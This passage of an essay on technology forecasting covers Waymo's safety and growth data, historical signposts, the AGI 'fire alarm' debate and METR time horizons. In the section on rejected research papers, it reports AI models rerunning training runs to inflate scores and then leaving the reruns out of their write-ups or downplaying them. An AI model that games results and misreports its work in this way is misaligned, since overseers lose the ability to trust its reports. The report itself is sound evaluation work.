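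Growth in California, Waymo's largest market, has been less steady. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the company's reports to the state regulator. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But it gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, while its cars drove 18% farther. Riders were aboard for only 52% of those miles. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing its cars for new areas, but the data don't show which.

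*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. In 2018, Waymo promised the same number of Jaguars for about 2022. The expected date for a fleet of that size has therefore slipped five years in about eight and a half, or roughly 0.6 years per year.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Tesla is trying to reach the same goal by gradually improving the driver-assistance software in cars it already sells. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls this approach a "false summit". A driver who is ready to take over hides the rare failures that matter most once the car has no driver. By the end of 2025, Tesla's results did not support its possible reply that its customers' cars meet far more rare situations than Waymo's small fleet does. Its taxi service in Austin, Texas,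 had started that June with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat, and Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. It began offering some rides without the employee in January 2026.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. At the end of 2025, the company was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

Baidu, the Chinese company closest to Waymo in size, reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and as many as 250,000 in a single week that October. Pony.ai, also Chinese, ended the year with more than 1,000 vehicles. Several companies in two countries have now offered paid rides, so the achievement doesn't depend on Waymo's engineers or California's weather.

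### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The most detailed comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024, covering 7.1 million driverless miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars had less than half as many police-reported crashes as human drivers and at least 80% fewer crashes with injuries.

A second article in the same journal, in 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. The human rate came from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. It also included an upward adjustment for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer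 that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%.

Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Claims are a useful check because they mostly reflect who was liable, and because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk.

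These figures may overstate Waymo's safety advantage. The company chose the cities where it operates, stays out of heavy snow, and withdraws its cars when conditions get too difficult. Its cars are new and well maintained, while the human average includes old cars, teenagers and drunk drivers, so a sober adult in a modern car would be a tougher comparison. The correction for unreported human crashes is an estimate.

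Another problem is that empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate even if it crashes as often as human drivers. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt, but Waymo drove almost half of its recent California miles with nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, however, or the roughly 80% reduction in crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

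Together, these objections could shrink the advantage considerably, but they would have to be very large to reverse it. It is much harder to say how the cars compare on fatal crashes, or on freeways, which the 2025 article left out. Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Closed lanes and school buses

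Crash rates also miss dangerous mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because several had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo had stopped using freeways in the spring and returned to them at the end of July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes eleven more times. One Waymo also drove onto the shoulder to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

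California's regulator called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet, although it had no permanent fix. It issued a second recall the same day because something had briefly blocked a car's view of a police officer whose hand signals it was following, leading to a collision.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also reports a federal inquiry into Waymos that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after a software update that was supposed to prevent them. KataGo's retraining had failed in much the same way, but Waymo, unlike a Go program, can avoid situations its cars handle badly. It gave up freeways, which made its service somewhat less convenient, and kept operating everywhere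 else.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published the 2018 rule, along with dated predictions, when most of the industry's promises were still a few years from their deadlines. Most of his predictions about driverless cars take the form "no earlier than" a certain year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Cruise charged for night-time rides in part of San Francisco from June 2022 |
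| The same in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026, but only with dedicated taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 |
| All streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

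The 2026 scorecard gives the first date as 2021. Waymo's 2020 service in the Phoenix suburbs would have come too early for either date, if suburbs count as a major city.

Brooks has reviewed the predictions every January. In the 2024 review, Brooks denied that San Francisco had a driverless service, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. A year later Brooks accepted that Waymo's service looked and felt like the one predicted for 2032, eight years early, but said it was not what everyone had expected because people were still involved. Brooks now labels such cases "hemming and hawing". In January 2026 Brooks thought it unlikely that Waymo could reach 50 cities before 2028, since it would have to double from 5 to 10 and then quintuple. Waymo had tripled to 15 by October, so it would have to more than triple again in 2027.

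Brooks's forecasts were far better than the executives', but their form makes them look slightly better than they were. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the event comes early, so a prediction that driverless taxis would never arrive would have scored just as well until Waymo's expansion. The 2032 prediction was the only one that could show whether Brooks was too pessimistic, and he was, unless remote assistance disqualifies the service.

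### Has the goal been met?

Waymo said in February 2026, "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality." Its customers have taken millions of rides with nobody in the driver's seat, and outside investors and lenders provided much of the $21 billion it raised that year. Waymos are now an ordinary sight in San Francisco.

Brooks's main objection is that the promised car would need no human input after being told where to go. Remote workers advise Waymo's cars, and freelancers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks wrote that the cars are believed to need remote help every few miles, but the Californian data show one stop for remote assistance every 205 miles. The data may omit requests that a worker answered before the car had to stop, but with one worker for every 43 cars, people can't be doing much of the driving.

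It still seems fair to call the taxis driverless with this level of help, just as a lift is still automatic although its emergency button connects to a person. The help affects the cost, however, and in 2018 Brooks proposed profit as the true test. Waymo doesn't publish its profits. The Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes other businesses and the cost of expansion.

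The stronger objection is how little territory driverless taxis cover. Most Americans still live outside Waymo's service areas, and its 15 million rides in 2025 were fewer than the trips and deliveries Uber handles worldwide in half a day. Driverless taxis have been demonstrated and carry paying passengers, but they are in ordinary use only in parts of a few cities. Tesla and others also promised a private car that could take its owner anywhere without supervision, but no one has demonstrated one.

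## Which signs separated the arrivals from the failed attempts

The broken driverless-car promises of 2015 to 2018 and the driverless taxis that now carry passengers came from the same industry a few years apart, with much the same technology. To show whether an observer could have told such cases apart in advance, the table scores the five arrivals and five failed attempts on the six signposts, using only what people could have known on the date shown. For arrivals, that date is before the stage that settled the matter, and for failures it is when many people still expected success. Go has no failed attempt because nobody thought an earlier program played at a champion's level.

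| Case | Judged in | Full-scale demonstration | Trend towards a threshold | Part from another industry | Money after missed dates | Customers for a lesser version | Expert dates no longer receding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived: reusable booster | January 2015 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrived: speech recognition | May 2010 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
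| Arrived: electric cars | End of 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Arrived: Go | December 2014 | n/a | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Arrived: driverless taxis | End of 2021 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed: Shuttle as a cheap launcher | 1985 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | ? |
| Failed: X-33 | 2000 | No | No | No | No | No | ? |
| Failed: 1990s dictation software | 1999 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? |
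| Failed: EV1 | 1999 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | ? |
| Failed: driverless promises | January 2018 | Partly | No | Yes | ? | Partly | ? |

A question mark means that there was no usable evidence either way.

### Demonstrations and enthusiasm

Demonstrations came before success and failure equally often, with one "yes" and three "partly" scores in each group. The EV1 was a complete, working car, so in 1999 it scored as well as the electric cars on sale in 2015.

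The partial scores are for demonstrations that left out the hard part. By January 2015, Falcon boosters had touched down softly on the sea, but none had survived. In both 1999 and 2010, speech software worked for a careful speaker or a narrow task. Waymo was running empty cars near Phoenix by January 2018 and carrying the public there by 2021, but suburbs are easier to drive in than a dense city. The Shuttle had shown that a spacecraft could fly again, but not that reusing one was cheap. The signpost doesn't apply to Go, because the demonstration itself met the goal.

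The time between demonstration and practical use also varied widely. The first soft touchdown came three years before a customer paid to fly on a used booster, while the EV1 came almost thirty years before electric cars were in ordinary use in China.

Enthusiasm seems to have been higher before the failures than before the arrivals, but the comparison is unfair because the failed attempts are by definition efforts that many people believed in. A magazine predicted in 1975 that the Shuttle's generation would replace most American expendable rockets, and carmakers later promised driverless taxis by 2021. Before the arrivals, an essayist declared speech recognition dead, two prominent electric-car companies went bankrupt, and Uber and Lyft gave up their driverless units.

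### Measured trends

Only electric cars clearly had a trend heading for a known threshold. Go showed such a trend if the observer used all six years of handicap results, but the last three were flat. Dictation software also had one in 1999, when error rates on shared tests had been falling for years and nobody knew that progress on conversational speech would stall in 2001. Rockets and driverless cars had no suitable public number, because launch companies kept their costs secret and serious crashes are too rare to measure in a small fleet.

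Trends did not separate the arrivals from the failed attempts here, because there was one clear case in each group. But of the six signposts, only a trend produces a date. The long-run fall in battery prices would have put the 2025 price about four years too late, and the line through the Go results was off by a year or two. Both trends gave at least five years' notice.

### Parts from other industries, and paying customers

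Whether a missing part was available from another industry separated the groups better. Three arrivals clearly had such a part and two partly did, while one failed attempt clearly had one and two partly did. Electric cars had laptop cells, and Go programs and driverless taxis had neural networks trained on graphics chips. The booster counts as a partial case because its landing mathematics came from research on Mars landers rather than from a product on sale. In 2010 the chips that would later make speech recognition succeed were already in shops, but hardly anyone knew that they were the missing part.

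The failures show that this sign is easy to see too early. The driverless car companies of 2018 had the same graphics chips as the later successes. By 1999 the power of home computers had grown far more than the tenfold that McCarthy had hoped would make speech recognition useful, so an observer could have thought the missing part had arrived. An observer of the EV1 could even have picked the right part, lithium-ion cells, which already powered camcorders but were much too expensive for a car.

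Customers were already paying for a lesser version before each of the five arrivals. They bought launches on single-use Falcon rockets, dictation programs, expensive or short-range electric cars, Go software and self-driving taxi rides in the Phoenix suburbs. Go is a weak example, because the hobby market was tiny and had nothing to do with DeepMind's success.

Two failures also clearly had paying customers. Doctors bought dictation software, and drivers leased the EV1. The Shuttle is rated "partly" because NASA charged well below cost. The driverless promises are also rated "partly" because Uber's passengers still rode with staff aboard. Brooks recalled that these cars were known for having two people in the front seat instead of one.

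These two signposts gave anything from under two years of notice to more than thirty:

| Arrival | Stage and date | Part available from | Notice | Customers paying from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable booster | Paid use, March 2017 | 2007 | 10 years | 2010 | 6 years |
| Speech recognition | Ordinary use, by 2021 | 2011 | 10 years | 1997 | 24 years |
| Electric cars | Ordinary use in China, by 2025 | 1991 | 34 years | 2008 | 17 years |
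| Go | Demonstration, October 2015 | 2012 | 3 years | 1998 | 17 years |
| Driverless taxis | Paid use in San Francisco, June 2022 | 2012 | 10 years | 2020 | under 2 years |

The 2012 dates are when, according to Brooks, neural networks overtook older methods of labelling images. The figures for speech and electric cars are upper limits, because ordinary use may have begun some years earlier. Several starting dates are also debatable. For example, counting from the first EV1 leases instead of Tesla's first deliveries would give electric cars 29 years of notice from customers, not 17.

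### Money and forecasts

Funding continued after missed dates in three of the four arrivals where an observer could check, and in two of the four failures. SpaceX kept paying for landing attempts after its parachutes failed, China kept subsidising electric cars, and Google's parent kept paying for Waymo. Speech recognition is rated "partly" because phone companies were investing by 2010 but had not yet missed any dates. DeepMind had not promised a date for Go, and the carmakers' deadlines were still ahead in January 2018, so neither had missed a date.

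Among the failures, the Shuttle kept its public funding, and by 1999 the Pentagon had supported speech research for more than a decade. Continued funding was a more useful sign within the driverless industry, where several companies quit after missing their dates but Waymo's owner kept going. Even there it could mislead, since General Motors missed its 2019 date, kept funding Cruise until 2024 and then closed it.

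The sixth signpost did worst. In all four arrivals with usable forecasts, the predicted dates were still moving later when the observer looked. Speech researchers' median forecast did not move earlier until 2015, four years after neural networks had ended the stagnation. Anyone who waited for dates to stop moving later would have missed the first Falcon landing and AlphaGo. How often the sign comes before failure is unknown, because none of the five failures has a comparable series of forecasts.

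### From a signpost to a probability

To turn a signpost into a probability, divide the share of successes that showed it by the share of failures that showed it. The result is the likelihood ratio. Then

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Among the clear cases, customers paid for a lesser version of the technology before 5 of 5 arrivals and 2 of 5 failures, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. If someone gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within some period, the odds are 0.25. Seeing customers pay for a lesser version multiplies those odds by 2.5, to 0.625, which is a probability of 0.625/1.625, or about 38%.

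Ten cases are too few for a number that precise. If the two "partly" scores count as "yes", the ratio drops to 1.25 and the answer to 24%. If the EV1's drivers don't count as paying customers, because their payments covered so little of what the car cost GM, the ratio rises to 5 and the answer to 56%. The same arithmetic implies that a technology without paying customers has no chance, since all five arrivals had them. A common correction is to add two imaginary cases to each group, one with the sign and one without. That makes the ratio 2 and gives 33% when the sign is present and about 6% when it is absent.

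Chance could also explain the pattern. If paying customers were assigned at random to seven of the ten cases, all five arrivals would have them one time in twelve. That is only mildly surprising, and even less so because this signpost was the best of six.

The cases also aren't independent. Graphics chips helped in three of the five arrivals, and Waymo belongs to both groups. Combining signposts makes this worse. The signpost of using a part from another industry has a ratio of 3 if only clear cases count, and multiplying that by another signpost's ratio of 2.5 would raise a 20% chance to 65%. But Tesla had a car to sell because it could buy laptop cells, so multiplying the ratios counts some of the same evidence twice.

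Hindsight affects all of these numbers, because someone who knew the outcomes chose the cases, the signposts and the dates of judgement. Moving the date for speech recognition from 2010 to 2012, for example, would change its score for a missing part from "partly" to "yes". The even split between successes and failures was also a choice, so it can't be used to judge whether 20% was a sensible starting point. Paying customers probably justify raising an estimate modestly, but not quoting a new one to the nearest percent.

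### Brooks's rule on the same cases

Brooks's rule, which separates technologies that exist only as prototypes from those already in use at scale, gives the right answer in five of the ten cases. Someone applying it in 2015 would have judged reusable boosters and electric cars to be close. It also correctly classes the X-33's spaceplane and the driverless taxis of 2018 as distant. The fifth case is speech recognition in 2010, where the rule works only if the observer counted putting a neural network inside the old system as a refinement, a step few researchers then expected.

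The rule fails for dictation software and the EV1. In 1999 people were already using dictation programs, and better accuracy looked like refinement. Brooks called electric cars easy in 2018 because of the industry's experience in making cars, but it had nearly as much when GM was building the EV1. The battery made the difference, and nothing in the rule would lead an observer to give one part more weight than all the others.

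The other three cases depend on interpretation. The Shuttle was in regular service in 1985, but hardly at scale. Go programs were on sale in 2014, but none used the evaluation method that later won. Applied at the end of 2021, the rule would have implied that driverless taxis were still some way off. That was wrong for paid use in San Francisco but still looks right for ordinary use across the country.

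Brooks could defend the rule in both failures by pointing to its last clause, that people may not adopt a technology that works, but that clause also makes the rule harder to test. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, and Brooks now thinks even that prediction was probably far too optimistic. The Falcon 9, the other "easy" technology, went from a total of 46 launches to 582 in eight years, growth that Brooks admits to not having foreseen. The rule classed both technologies as easy but gave no way to predict which would spread quickly.

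### Will there be an agreed signal?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for an agreed sign that AGI is close. He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it acceptable to leave. He expected no such alarm for AGI, only evidence that somebody can always dispute.

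Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" often just means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the answer is decades or two years away. Progress also depends on whoever knows most, so people outside the leading project may see no sign of it. In hindsight, people know which events mattered and imagine that the signs were clear.

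Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, tentatively. He concluded that people who could not rule out much over two years had no basis for confidence about what would happen over decades.

One reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay helps explain why receding forecasts were such a poor guide. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. With one roll a year, the expected date recedes by exactly a year every year, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. So if a goal depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, a forecast that recedes at this rate is compatible with arrival next year.

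Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he had misunderstood fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm also rang. Grace thinks alarms work in other ways, by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, carrying the authority of whoever runs the building, and giving a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgment.

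Grace also argued that societies usually respond to danger without any single alarm. A few people notice something, others check it, and concern grows with the evidence. A small group of scientists was the first to worry about genetic engineering in the 1970s, and others opposed them until the Asilomar conference on its risks. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences prompted several countries to ban the chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer, but only because smaller groups had already investigated. Grace advises people to keep reading the evidence and to correct for the embarrassment that makes them too calm.

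Yudkowsky and Grace disagree most about whether the evidence improves before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very close to AGI, while Grace expected the evidence and the discussion to keep developing. The histories here support both views. DeepMind kept its first Go win over a professional secret for about three months, which fits Yudkowsky's account well. Booster landings fit Grace's account, because SpaceX tested in public and an outside expert correctly judged in January 2015 that a landing was close. Observers can expect more notice when tests are public and repeated.

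Even so, 14 of the 60 entries in the table above are marked "partly", and reasonable people could dispute many of the others. So Yudkowsky is probably right that no sign will convince everyone. But Grace points out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what they mean. Observers can do the same with signposts by writing down, before the result is known, what would change their minds.

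### Sudden jumps

An observer who relies on gradual evidence also needs to know how often technologies improve too suddenly for it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measured sudden jumps in terms of how many years ahead of trend they were:

jump = (improvement since the last record ÷ usual improvement per year) − years since the last record

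Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts (2019) looked specifically for jumps, gathering about ninety suggestions from social media, personal contacts and a bounty, and even searching for images of abrupt graphs. In the 38 trends it examined, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them at least a hundred years. Many of these trends were too messy for a jump to be surprising. Excluding those left 14 jumps of a century or more, which came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest, about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

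The 32% figure is at best a rough upper limit for technologies in general because of how the researchers chose the cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies showed big changes. Its guess is that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the total and possibly still too high.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Go probably didn't have such a jump either. In March 2016 AlphaGo played at least two and a half grades above the best established program. At the earlier pace of about one grade a year, that lead was two or three years, though the scale stops at the top professional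 grade and understates the gap. Experts had expected to wait about another decade, so much of the surprise came from their forecasts rather than from a break in the trend.

Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Long-range missiles are a clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon would leap as soon as rockets had the range.

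Grace also found that a jump often marked the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace had not measured this carefully, but the pattern suggests that an observer surprised by a jump should expect progress to stay fast rather than return to its old pace.

To anticipate a jump like the one in 1919, an observer has to track the fastest-improving newcomer, even while it is too weak to set records. In Go, that newcomer was the move-predicting network, which on its own still lost most games against established programs in early 2015.

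## Which technical and commercial signs AI shows at the end of 2026

People who talk about human-level AI can mean at least three different goals, and the evidence looks different for each.

The first goal is AI that does most of the work people now do at a computer. An employer would have to prefer it to a new employee for most tasks, even after paying someone to check its output. The second is AI that automates AI research. This covers fewer tasks but gets more attention because such a system could help build its successors. The third is AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It has the strictest threshold because a system that lacks even one important ability doesn't qualify.

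Automated AI research comes closest to a written definition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defined a lower bar in its safety policy, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company could pass that bar while people still did many of Epoch's tasks.

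### Famous proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Nobody can yet explain in ordinary mathematical terms why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

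Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some terms. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

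In October, OpenAI released 372 results in one day, after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

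These results easily meet one condition of the first signpost, that the builders must not arrange the test. Mathematicians had posed many of the problems decades before anyone built the models. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof checker can reject the failures. OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of the problems it tried, and its attempts at the other 91% wasted only computing time. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000, which is cheap for a solved problem. An office assistant that completed 9% of its tasks would be useless unless an equally cheap check could pick out the good work.

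The proofs will also take time to become useful in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct applications of the October results, but expected some once people understood the new ideas.

### Rejected research papers

AI has done much worse at open-ended research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that the tested models had never seen. Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, without internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after they allowed for slower training and excluded gains from repeating runs. Fable 5's method brought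 no improvement.

Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs in search of better scores. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by luck, the best will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. Both models had written in their notes that the reruns would inflate their results. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored higher but still did not match the paper's results.

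The test was demanding because SDPO is a published success. Most researchers' ideas fail too, so a typical human expert with the same computing time might also have fallen short.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers instead of on tasks with fixed scores. An agent is a model that can run programs and use tools by itself. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results like conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

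The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions much like the human authors' but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all these failures.

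Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and the team discusses this as a possible bias. But the AI's failure to use the available time and money is visible in the logs and doesn't depend on the graders' judgment.

Tests of newer models gave similar results. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None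 met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capabilities.

### How METR measures task length

The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, which describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The length is the time a skilled person would need, and the AI itself may take much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

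1. METR pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.

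3. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly P falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is one half.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists how the horizon has grown:

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
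| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The horizon grew 1,440-fold in about four years, doubling every four to five months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

The latest time horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and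 colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement.

Statisticians have found the growth rate more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth around 2023 and 2024 may have come from AI passing through this easier range.

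### Short tasks at work

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly if an employer demands more. The table uses a horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.8:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

The last two rows stretch the curve beyond what METR can check, since measuring 99% success would take many more short tasks.

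Figures from real work are even lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gaps were smaller but still 33-fold and 41-fold.

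Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If a quarter of requests are impossible whatever their length, even a perfect worker can't reach an 80% success rate. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which office work often lacks. METR warns in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. People who share the chart often ignore this warning, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains.

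### Is there a usability threshold?

Battery analysts agreed in advance that electric cars would compete once batteries cost roughly $100 per kWh, but nobody has agreed on a time horizon at which AI could replace an office worker. If the threshold is a month of work (167 hours), the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to that level by May 2027 if it doubles every four months, or by spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. For a threshold of a year of work (2,000 hours), the dates become summer 2028 and mid-2030. Requiring 80% success adds 10 to 17 months, assuming the same β. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings, or one to two years at these rates.

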